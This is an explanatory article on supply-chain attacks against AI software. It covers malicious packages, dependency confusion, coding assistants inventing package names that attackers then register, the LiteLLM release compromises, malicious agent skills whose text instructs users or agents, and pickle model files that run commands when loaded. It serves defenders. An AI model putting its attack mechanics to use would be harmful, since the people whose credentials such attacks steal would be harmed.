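# Malicious packages and malicious models in AI supply chains, and why software bills of materials miss them

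## How AI software is assembled and what a software bill of materials records

A supply-chain attack harms the users of a product through a component that they or the product's makers obtained from someone else. Developers build the ordinary code of artificial intelligence (AI) products largely from open-source packages, which are units of reusable code that their authors publish under a name and a version. They also download pretrained models, whose behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers learned in training. An attacker can hide harmful code in a package or a model's files, or train harmful behaviour into the model's weights.

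The usual way to track a program's components is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the components and the relationships between them. SBOMs were originally meant for tracing known flaws. They are poorly suited to tracing malicious packages and models, partly because of how developers assemble AI software and partly because of what an SBOM records.

### The parts of a customer-support chatbot

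If a retailer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders and returns, the developer writes a small amount of Python and gets nearly everything else from other people.

The packages come from PyPI, the public registry for Python. A registry is a service that distributes packages. PyPI has around 740,000 projects and 120 billion downloads a month, according to *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot needs PyTorch for the arithmetic of neural networks, Transformers for loading language models, PEFT for attaching small add-ons to them, and a web framework for receiving customers' messages. Each is a dependency, a component that the chatbot needs to run. Each also has its own dependencies, which are transitive dependencies of the chatbot, and the developer may never have heard of most of them.

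The developer lists the direct dependencies in a manifest, which for Python is usually a text file named requirements.txt. An entry can pin an exact version, allow a range, or give no version. The instructions for PEFT in Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, for example, specify a range, version 0.19.1 or later. Python's installer, pip, then picks versions that satisfy all the entries and downloads them with their transitive dependencies. If the manifest contains ranges, pip can therefore install different code from it next month than it does today. Some teams guard against this with a lock file, which fixes the exact version of every package, direct or transitive.

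The language model comes from a model hub, a public service that distributes models. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, hosts over 3 million models, according to its *Hub documentation*. Each model is in a repository, a folder that keeps a history of its changes. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that a single line of code containing a model's name, such as "google/gemma-7b", downloads both the weights and a configuration, which contains settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The Transformers library builds an empty model from the configuration and then fills in the weights. The download usually includes smaller files too, such as a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes, and a chat template, which arranges the retailer's instructions and the customer's messages into one continuous text.

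The same model name can refer to different files over time, because by default the library downloads whatever is on the repository's main branch. The developer can instead pin the model to one exact revision by giving its commit hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. A commit hash is a fingerprint of a stored state of the whole repository. A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, explains that "main" is a moving label, which the library resolves to a particular commit during loading. Hugging Face recommends pinning a revision for models that bring their own Python code, because that code may otherwise change between downloads.

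To tailor the general-purpose base model to customer service, the developer adds an adapter published by another user of the hub. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model. One example in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* consists of two files, a configuration file and a 6.3 MB weights file. The configuration file names the base model in a text field. The PEFT library reads that field, downloads the model and applies the adapter to it. A developer who enters only the adapter's name therefore gets the base model that a stranger named in the configuration file.

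The chatbot then moves to production. The retailer's build server installs the packages again from the manifest and packs them with the developer's code into a container image, a bundle of files from which any number of servers can start the same program. Because weights often run to many gigabytes, a team may leave them out of the image and have each server download them from the hub at start-up. In that case the code is fixed at build time, but each server loads whatever version of the model the hub supplies when the server starts, unless the developer has pinned a revision.

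The retailer may also sign the image. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Neither a valid signature nor a matching hash is evidence that the file was harmless to begin with.

### Where the SBOM came from and what it was for

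The bill of materials comes from manufacturing, where it is a structured list of the parts and sub-assemblies in a product, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025). In 2018 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, began discussions on applying the idea to software. Executive Order 14028 of May 12, 2021 gave the department 60 days to define the minimum contents of a software bill of materials, and NTIA published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* on July 12, 2021. It specifies seven data fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, other unique identifiers, its dependency relationship, the author of the SBOM data and a timestamp.

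Most of those fields identify a component well enough to look it up elsewhere, above all in a vulnerability database. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, typically an honest mistake by the component's developers. Once someone publicly discloses a vulnerability, it can receive a CVE identifier, which is a public reference number. The CVE catalogue has one record for each vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*.

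Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021, is the standard example of why SBOMs are needed. Reichmann and colleagues note that a patch was available after 16 days. Finding the affected products was harder, because Log4j was often an indirect dependency, several layers down. A US review board suggested that the vulnerability could persist for a decade or longer. An organisation with an accurate SBOM for each of its products could have searched those SBOMs for Log4j.

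SBOMs also serve purposes such as keeping an inventory and complying with licences, but NTIA put tracking vulnerabilities first and described the SBOM as "a starting point that builds on identified vulnerabilities". The method finds flaws in known components only if somebody has already discovered them and published them against a name and a range of versions.

### How tools make an SBOM

To produce an SBOM for the chatbot, the retailer runs a generator over the project. Reichmann and colleagues read the source code of five open-source generators (cdxgen, Syft, Trivy, ORT and Microsoft's sbom-tool) and found that all of them rely heavily on manifests and lock files, whose regular structure makes them easy to parse. Cdxgen, Syft and Trivy can also open built files such as Java archives. Only cdxgen scans the project's source code for dependencies, and only with options that are off by default.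 *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative built into GitHub, the code-hosting platform, which exports an SBOM from its dependency graph. The graph summarizes the manifests and lock files in a repository, plus any dependencies that the repository's maintainers submit.

An SBOM's contents depend on when the generator runs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security distinguish six types of SBOM by stage: design, source, build, analysed, deployed and runtime. A source SBOM for the chatbot lists the packages the developer requested in requirements.txt, whereas an analysed SBOM, which a tool extracts from the finished image, lists what pip installed. The two can differ whenever the manifest leaves versions open. In Reichmann and colleagues' Python tests, Syft and Trivy passed only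 the test that pinned an exact version, because by default neither tool guesses a version that the manifest leaves unspecified.

The generator writes its findings in one of two common formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, which is also an ISO standard. The security foundation OWASP introduced CycloneDX, and Ecma International has since standardised it. Rajbahadur and colleagues consider the formats' core capabilities comparable, with SPDX chosen more often for licences and provenance and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities. A CycloneDX file begins with a header that gives the format and the specification version, both required by Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard*. Metadata about the SBOM follows, and then the component records.

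Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, reproduce part of a real file, which cdxgen generated in October 2024 for deepface, an open-source face-recognition project in Python. One of its component records has these main fields:

| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| author | Tim Esler | Person who wrote the component |
| name | facenet-pytorch | Name of the package |
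| version | 2.5.3 | Exact release |
| licenses | MIT | Terms of use |
| purl | pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3 | Look-up key for other databases |
| bom-ref | pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3 | Label for cross-references inside the SBOM |

The package URL, or purl, combines a package's type, name and version in one string. The example record in CycloneDX's *Software Components*, for an invented application, also includes hashes and a second kind of identifier. It lists the methods a tool used to identify the component, with a confidence for each: 0.1 for a matching filename, 0.7 for a matching hash and 0.9 for a fingerprint of the code's structure.

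### How tools match an SBOM against known flaws

A second tool looks up each component record in one or more vulnerability databases, usually by its purl or its CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), the naming scheme of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). If a new CVE covered every version of facenet-pytorch up to 2.5.3, the tool would check the record against that range and report a match, and the maintainers of deepface would know to upgrade. The tool checks the chatbot's packages in the same way. A company can repeat these checks every night for thousands of products without inspecting the products themselves.

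The comparison is only as reliable as the names and versions on both sides. Reichmann and colleagues created a small Java package for their tests, and the SBOM generators listed it under several names. Some used the bare package name, while others added the publisher's prefix with differing punctuation. A person can see that these are the same package, but a simple text comparison would not match them. Versions cause similar problems. Bhuiyan and colleagues generated SBOMs for 10,000 popular GitHub repositories in ten programming languages. In nearly every language, they could map GitHub's SBOMs to more vulnerabilities than those from three rival tools, but they stress that accurate matching depends on having an exact version for each component.

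Generators also list different packages for the same program. Wang and colleagues ran six of them on 3,287 real repositories and found that the average consistency between tools in detecting packages was only 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the language. The gaps remained when they repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the tools. Some of the differences probably come from format and spelling, so the figure doesn't measure how many components the tools missed. Still, two honest suppliers using different generators can provide very different inventories of the same code.

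The databases also have gaps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the NVD and has traditionally added details to each CVE record, including the affected products in CPE form. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Under a policy that SecurityWeek (2026) reported in April, NIST now concentrates on flaws that attackers are known to exploit and on flaws in critical software or software that federal agencies use. NIST (2026) also announced that it would move its backlog of CVEs from before March 1, 2026 into a category labeled "Not Scheduled". A tool that depends on NIST's product data can miss a flaw in that category even if the SBOM lists the component correctly.

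### The 2026 minimum elements

The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaced the NTIA document on July 29, 2026 after a public draft in August 2025. Security agencies and ministries from more than a dozen countries signed it alongside CISA. It is guidance and creates no new legal requirements. The seven data fields of 2021 have become 17, of which eight describe each component:

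| Component field | Content | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Entity that created the component | Replaces "supplier name" |
| Name | Name that the producer assigned | Now allows several entries |
| Version | Producer's identifier for a specific release | Authors should mark a missing version as unknown |
| Identifiers | At least one look-up key, such as a purl or CPE | Replaces "other unique identifiers" |
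| Dependency relationship | Which component needs which other one | Clearer definition |
| Hash value | Fingerprint of the executable component | New |
| Hash algorithm | Method that produced the fingerprint | New |
| Licence | Terms under which the component is available | New |

The field changed from supplier to producer because "supplier" could mean either the people who wrote a package or the service that distributed it, and tools often left the field empty. None of the GitHub SBOMs that Bhuiyan and colleagues examined fully met the 2021 minimum, because they lacked supplier information. CISA now wants the SBOM's author to state that a component's provenance is unknown when no producer is apparent.

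The hash is the most important addition for detecting tampering. The name and version identify which release of PyTorch the chatbot is supposed to contain, while the hash lets the retailer check whether the file on its server is identical to the one in the inventory. The definition covers an "executable component artifact", and an author without access to that artifact should enter the value as unknown.

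The other nine fields describe the SBOM itself. The author and timestamp fields date from 2021. The new fields are the author's digital signature, the name and version of the data format, the name and version of the generating tool, a version number for the SBOM, and the generation context, which records whether the SBOM was made before, during or after the build. The generation context lets a recipient tell whether an SBOM was made from the chatbot's manifest or from its finished image. The signature lets the recipient confirm who issued the SBOM and that it arrived unaltered, but CISA's minimum elements don't address whether the contents are accurate and complete.

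CISA applies these fields to all software, AI systems included, and adds none specifically for models or datasets. It also recommends reading SBOMs together with security advisories, in which a producer says whether a vulnerability affects a component and whether a fix is coming. If the developers of the chatbot's web framework published a CVE, the retailer could look up the package in its SBOM, read the advisory and decide within minutes whether to take the chatbot offline.

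## How malicious packages arrive and when their code runs

The routine for handling vulnerabilities begins when someone finds an honest mistake and announces it, but an attacker who writes a malicious package plans the harm and hides it. Once the code runs, it can copy a machine's passwords in seconds, long before anyone writes an advisory. The attacker only has to get the package onto a machine and get its code to run.

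### Lookalike names and dependency confusion

Almost anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm under an unused name. The simplest attack, typosquatting, uses a name that differs from a popular package's by a letter or a hyphen, and relies on developers mistyping the popular name. Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some are typosquats, and attackers share others in the hope that people will install them. PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies partly on outside researchers to scan them and report malware.

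Attackers now imitate popular AI tools. One set of lookalike npm packages from early 2026 included three that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and one that imitated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. GitGuardian (2026) lists two campaigns of typosquatting and credential theft among the attacks that hit npm and PyPI between early June and mid-July.

Dependency confusion works even if the developer types everything correctly. Many companies keep private packages on an internal registry and configure pip to search both that registry and PyPI. If an attacker learns the name of a private package and publishes a public one under the same name, pip may install the public one, typically because the attacker has given it a higher version number. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan used harmless test packages to show that the method worked against more than 35 companies,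 including Apple and Microsoft.

This attack hit PyTorch at the end of 2022. PyTorch's nightly builds for Linux, which are daily test versions, needed a package called torchtriton that the project hosted on its own index. Someone registered the same name on PyPI, and from December 25 to December 30, anyone who installed a nightly build with pip got the malicious package. It collected environment variables, which often contain passwords, and files from the user's home folder, including the SSH keys that give access to remote servers. The code ran only in programs that explicitly imported the package, which PyTorch didn't do by default. The maintainers replaced the dependency with one called pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

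### Package names that coding assistants invent

A language model that writes code sometimes suggests a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker registers the invented name, the next developer who accepts the same suggestion installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist, whose names attackers could register. They had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, and checked the recommended packages against lists of those on PyPI and npm. Of the recommended packages, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and the models invented 205,474 different names.

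An attacker needs invented package names that a model will produce repeatedly. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Anyone with access to the same model could therefore have collected the recurring names by asking ordinary programming questions. The method counted any registered name as a real package, so it could not detect attacks that had already succeeded.

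Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models recommended a package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist under that name, and registered an empty one on PyPI. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Neither Lanyado nor Spracklen and colleagues measured how often criminals use this method. Spracklen and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages may differ greatly from the rates for current assistants. A coding agent can now look up a name in the registry before using it, but that check is useless once an attacker has registered the name. Some agents also run the installation command themselves, so a person may never read the name.

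### Takeover of an established package

All of these attacks depend on somebody installing the wrong package. An attacker who takes over a legitimate package instead reaches its existing users through their normal updates. Checking the package's spelling, age or download count doesn't protect them, because the malicious code is in a new release of the genuine package.

Attackers can get malware into a package by taking over its maintainer's account. In September 2025, attackers used a fake support email to take over an npm maintainer's account and added malware to 18 packages. Together these had more than 2.6 billion downloads a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Massive npm hack poisons 18 packages with billions of downloads* (2025).

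The other way in is the release pipeline, the automated steps that test a project's code, build the package and publish it. Security teams call this automation CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery. To publish, the pipeline needs credentials that the registry accepts, often a token, which is a long string that works like a password. Whoever steals the token or controls the pipeline can publish a release without knowing anyone's password.

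GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company, found that before 2024 attackers mainly broke into compilers and build processes, or slowly earned a project's trust until it granted them publishing rights. In 2025 and 2026 they turned to the accounts and CI systems of existing maintainers, as reported in TechTargetジャパン's *npmやPyPIなどで悪性パッケージ約3万1000件 開発端末から秘密鍵を奪う手口* (2026). *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that Google has also seen growing activity against open-source repositories.

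These attacks also spread from one package to another. Malware in one package steals tokens from the developers who install it, and attackers can use those tokens to compromise any packages those developers maintain. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it yields new credentials.

### When the code runs

Some malicious code runs during installation. An npm package can include scripts that npm runs automatically before or after installing it. A Python source package can run code while pip builds it, but a wheel, the prebuilt format that pip prefers, can't run code during installation. Installation code is the easiest kind to find because a scanner can check a few known places, or install the package on an isolated machine and record what happens. Users can also turn off npm's install scripts. If they don't, the scripts run even on build servers that install the package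 but never use it.

Other code runs whenever Python starts, because Python reads certain files in its packages folder at startup. These files mainly list other places to look for modules, but they can also contain code. A malicious package that adds such a file runs its code in every Python program on the machine, even programs that don't use the package. The retailer would not find this exposure by reading the chatbot's own code. Most packages don't need such a file, so an unexpected one is a strong warning sign.

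Malicious code can also run on import, when a program loads the package. An automated test that only installs the package will miss this code, and a machine can have the package installed without ever running it. On May 11, 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including mistralai, the Python library of the AI company Mistral. The developers of LiteLLM, a tool for calling language models, said their users were safe because the malware ran on import and LiteLLM calls Mistral's service directly, without importing mistralai.

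A package can download its harmful code when it is imported, so the published files need not contain it. In a worm campaign that hit npm and PyPI, JFrog, a software security company, found PyPI packages that fetched their payload from the attackers' server on import. At first the server returned only a text naming the attackers, but later it returned a credential stealer. The package files had not changed, so a scan or a hash of them would have given the same result before and after the switch.

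The hardest malicious code to catch runs only in ordinary use, for example when a program calls one particular function. A test has to use the package much as real users do to trigger it. One of the packages in the September 2026 worm, described below, worked this way.

### What attackers find on an AI developer's machine

AI developers usually keep keys for paid model services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's on their machines, and a thief can use these keys immediately at the owner's expense. Many developers also have cloud credentials because they train or run models on rented computers, and those credentials may give access to training data or customer records. Developers often store these keys and credentials in environment variables and configuration files, which any program they run can normally read.

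LiteLLM puts even more of these keys in one place. It is a Python library that calls more than 100 model services in a single format, and also a proxy server, or AI gateway, through which a company's teams share access to those services. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), explains that the proxy stores the providers' keys in a database, so one compromised server exposes all the accounts behind it. Trend Micro says the group behind the first LiteLLM attack was not specifically targeting AI infrastructure. The attackers reached LiteLLM through a developer tool that it happened to use, and the stored keys made it unusually valuable.

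### LiteLLM in March 2026

The first attack began in another project. On March 19, attackers redirected version labels in the GitHub repository of a Trivy add-on to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Trivy is the security scanner that also generates SBOMs, and LiteLLM's pipeline ran it to check LiteLLM's code. The malicious release stole credentials from the pipelines that used it. PyPI says the attackers obtained an API token this way.

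On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they apparently bypassed the project's pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. The source code on GitHub remained clean, so a developer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong.

The malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, and tokens for Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In both versions, the code ran when a program imported the proxy module. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that version 1.82.8 also added a file that ran the code every time Python started. PyPI's report says, less precisely, that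 the malware ran on installation. The difference affects clean-up because a machine that installed 1.82.7 but never imported the proxy module would have had the malicious file without running it.

A mistake in the malware exposed the attack. A developer named McMahon found that a machine ran out of memory shortly after Python started, and traced the problem to the newly installed LiteLLM package. According to Snyk, the malware started a new Python process, which ran the malware again and started another process, in an endless loop. McMahon published the findings on the website of FutureSearch, the company that first reported the release to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the owner's account closed the public GitHub issue about the malware as "not planned", while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch took this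 as a sign that the attackers also controlled the maintainer's account.

LiteLLM and PyPI differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's timeline puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine, which stopped further downloads, 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 downloads a minute across all versions, so 119,000 in 40 minutes would be well above its usual total, and the longer period fits the count better. LiteLLM (2026) says that PyPI and the project had deleted the packages by 16:00 UTC, and it advised anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 to check for them.

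PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, so they took the newest version each time. Many of these were probably automated, since few people reinstall a package by hand every day. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image pinned its dependencies. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of CI/CD pipelines. Far fewer organisations may have suffered an intrusion.

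LiteLLM replaced its credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate, and compared earlier releases with the source code on GitHub. On March 30 it announced a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments and a stricter separation of releases. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which uses tokens that expire quickly instead of a permanent token that a thief could use months after stealing it.

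### LiteLLM in October 2026

The second attack used a master key that LiteLLM knew it had leaked. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by LiteLLM staff members Jensen and Wang (2026), traces the attack to May 27, when a configuration file containing the key went into a public GitHub repository. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

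The key gave access to LiteLLM's deployment of an experimental platform on which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub. The platform needed a GitHub token, and someone had given it one from the organisation owner's account, with all of the owner's powers. On October 10, four and a half months after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token. GitHub treats this type of token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it did not require a second check before sensitive changes.

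The attacker then added workflows to internal repositories to extract any secrets available to the pipeline. These included similar tokens from two engineers with maintainer rights. On other internal systems the attacker looked mainly for keys to model services.

LiteLLM published its releases from a separate, tightly restricted repository. The attacker first tried to get approval for a change that would make this repository fetch the package from a malicious one. When that failed, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change directly. A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but earlier that week the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers release a version, so that it could ship fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved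 it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, but they believe the attacker wanted to leave fewer traces in the logs.

The pipeline published the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 on October 21. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, it was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the container images were available from 11:46 to 14:20. This time the images were compromised too, including those labeled "latest" and "main-stable", which many servers fetch automatically. Customers who used the separate enterprise registry were safe.

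The package added three files to Python's packages folder, and Python loaded two of them at every start. One was a credential stealer. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that it collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, pipeline secrets, browser passwords, tokens for AI tools and the provider keys in a LiteLLM proxy's database. The other started a background program that ran the stealer again every hour and could download and run more code from the attacker. Installing a clean version over the malicious one wasn't enough, so the Korean post advised users to delete the malicious files first. Affected users also had to replace every secret the machine could reach.

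LiteLLM's staff learned of the release shortly before 13:00 UTC, more than an hour after publication, and immediately began removing it. Jensen and Wang don't say who alerted them. Removing the container images took longest, because the team had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. The company then removed all members from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker had not reached.

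About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models the accounts could reach, according to the security company Wiz (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Criminals use such accounts to run AI services and leave the owners with the bill. Wiz estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads. By October 26, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Martin also reports that Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but the October attacker remains unidentified.

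The changes after March had addressed a stolen publishing token. In October the attacker did not need one, because the official pipeline published the release and, as LiteLLM acknowledges, signed it. An SBOM made that morning would have listed the package's correct name and an official version number. But Singh compared the package with the public source code and found a line in its build settings that appeared in no public commit. The release also came from later code than LiteLLM had labeled 1.107.0. LiteLLM had used the same kind of comparison to clear its older versions after the March attack.

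PyPI's advice to developers would have protected users both times. It recommends a lock file that includes hashes, so that pip refuses a file that differs from the recorded one, and a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. A cooldown only helps if someone detects the malware during the wait. PyPI had quarantined or removed all three malicious LiteLLM versions within hours, and JFrog says that every malicious package in the worm campaign it analysed had been flagged in under 24 hours. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a vulnerability scanner. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular update tools, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

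### The worm of September 2026

On September 23, a month before the second LiteLLM attack, somebody published malicious releases of two packages across npm and PyPI. Both packages were from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Aikido discovered the campaign and named it supplychain.local. The malware, a worm called sckit, contained code to spread itself.

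The affected release on PyPI was MemoryOS 2.0.34. On npm, versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of a plugin for OpenClaw were malicious, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean, so inspecting 0.1.24 would not have shown whether the next update was safe. The latest versions on both registries were malicious when Aikido found them, so an ordinary installation command could fetch them.

According to a reconstruction by the security company SafeDep, the attackers added code to MemTensor's release workflows on GitHub. The code captured the npm and PyPI tokens just before publication. How the attackers got permission to change the workflows is still unconfirmed.

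MemoryOS ran its malware when it was imported, and the npm plugin ran its malware when OpenClaw started and used its memory. Neither did so during installation, so turning off npm's install scripts didn't stop the plugin's malware, and a scanner that checked only those scripts could miss it. Once running, sckit searched the home folder and the environment of other processes for tokens to npm, PyPI, GitHub and GitLab, for Amazon and SSH keys, and for credentials to services such as Slack, Stripe and Hugging Face. A stolen Hugging Face token with write access would let an attacker change models as well as packages.

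With a stolen publishing token, sckit could release new malicious versions of the victim's own packages on either registry. It also contained a template for a GitHub workflow that would restart it after every code change, but Aikido found no public repository where it had inserted that workflow. By September 28, researchers had confirmed no affected packages beyond MemTensor's two. The worm appeared on both registries because the attackers held MemTensor's tokens for both, and there was no evidence that it had yet spread by itself.

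Other worms had already spread further. GitGuardian reports that one, Miasma, moved across npm until June 5 and reached a software development kit from the voice-AI company Vapi. Another, IronWorm, infected 36 npm packages before researchers stopped it.

### Agent skills

A skill is a folder of instructions in ordinary language, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads for a particular task. Users share skills through public registries, such as ClawHub for OpenClaw, much as programmers share packages. A skill can do harm through its scripts, like any package, or through its text, if the agent or its user follows a harmful instruction. A scanner that looks only for malicious code will miss harmful instructions in the text. An agent can also install a skill while working, with no entry in a requirements.txt file.

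In February 2026 the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. Those skills looked useful but told users to first install a supposed prerequisite, which was malware that stole passwords and other data. This old trick suits skills because users expect to follow set-up instructions. In August 2026 the security research group Zenity Labs reported cloned skills, which resemble lookalike packages.

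Later counts of malicious skills are higher. JFrog detected 969, according to BriefGlance's *JFrog Report Reveals Surge in Software Supply Chain Attacks*. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026), which draws on a public database of malware reports, lists malicious ClawHub skills among the three main trends for January to May 2026. The 12% figure from February covers one young registry and is mostly the result of one campaign, so it doesn't show how common malicious skills are elsewhere.

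### Counts of malicious packages

Published counts of malicious packages differ by more than a factor of ten. The largest comes from Sonatype, which sells supply-chain security tools, and appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*.

| Who counted | Count | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | 454,648 new malicious packages | 2025 | Open-source packages; its report also gives download totals for Maven Central, PyPI, npm and NuGet |
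| JFrog | 177,000 new malicious packages | Annual report for 2026 | Open-source packages, with a 451% yearly rise on npm |
| OpenSourceMalware | More than 166,000 threats | Whole database, as of May 2026 | 16 software ecosystems |
| GMO Flatt Security | About 31,000 malicious packages | February 19 to August 18, 2026 | About 19 million samples from six registries, including npm and PyPI |

GMO Flatt Security's figure is the easiest to interpret because the company reported how many packages it examined. It found that about 0.16% were malicious, which it defined as packages whose distribution should stop. OpenSourceMalware adds a median of 1,000 reports a week, or roughly 50,000 a year. Sonatype's annual count is about nine times that. Differences in coverage may explain part of the gap, as may differences in how the two sources count spam and repeated uploads of the same malware under thousands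 of names.

None of these counts measures harm. A typosquat that nobody installed adds as much to the total as LiteLLM 1.107.0, which had 49,000 downloads. Download counts are also imperfect, because one automated pipeline can download a package hundreds of times, and a download doesn't prove that the code ran. ReversingLabs (2026) reported a 73% increase in detections of malicious open-source packages in 2025, but detections also rise when companies scan more packages or get better at recognising malware.

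## Model files that run code when they are loaded

Loading some model files runs code, so it means trusting the author, just as installing a package does. The risk is less obvious with a model because its weights are only numbers. But a trained model in a computer's memory is a Python object with layers, settings and functions, and several file formats store instructions that another computer carries out to rebuild that object. An attacker can write such instructions too. They run with all the permissions of the person or server that loads the model, so they can reach the same keys and passwords as a malicious package.

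### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's general format for serialisation, which means turning objects in memory into a file. PyTorch's traditional model files, which end in .bin, .pt or .pth, are essentially zip archives with a pickle file inside (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024, *Models Are Codes*).

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a very simple machine, which Python simulates when it loads the file. The machine keeps its values on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items only at the top. To rebuild one layer of a neural network, the instructions are roughly as follows:

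1. Import the class that defines this kind of layer and put it on the stack.
2. Put the layer's settings, such as its size, on the stack.
3. Take the class and the settings off the stack, call the class with those settings, and put the resulting layer on the stack.
4. Attach the layer's weights.
5. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack.

Whoever creates a pickle file chooses what it imports. By default, pickle doesn't check whether an imported function or class is related to neural networks, and it calls ordinary functions the same way it calls classes. Some of Python's standard functions run operating-system commands. If a file names one of these and passes it a command instead of a layer's settings, loading the file runs the command. Pickle makes the call with an instruction named REDUCE. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos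 and Mirakhorli, 2024) identifies REDUCE as the instruction attackers use.

The attacker can leave the rest of a genuine model intact, so it still works after loading. Casey and colleagues added a harmless test command to their own copies of 8,604 pickle-based files from Hugging Face, and it ran in 95% of them. It failed in the others mainly because libraries were missing.

Harmless model files also need instructions that call functions, so finding these instructions is only weak evidence that a file is malicious. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of getattr, a function that Hugging Face labels unsafe, in model files, and none of those they inspected was malicious. Identifying a malicious file requires checking which function it calls and what it passes to that function.

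The attack works only if the victim's software accepts arbitrary functions. PyTorch now loads only weights by default and limits pickle files to an approved list of functions, according to Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks. Developers are still exposed if they turn off that restriction, use an old version of PyTorch, or load pickle files with a library without such a limit.

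Keras, another framework for neural networks, has a similar weakness. A Keras model can include a Lambda layer, which wraps a function the model's author wrote. The older HDF5 format stores that function as compiled Python code, which can run when someone loads the model. Keras 2.13 tightened the handling of these layers.

### From download to compromise

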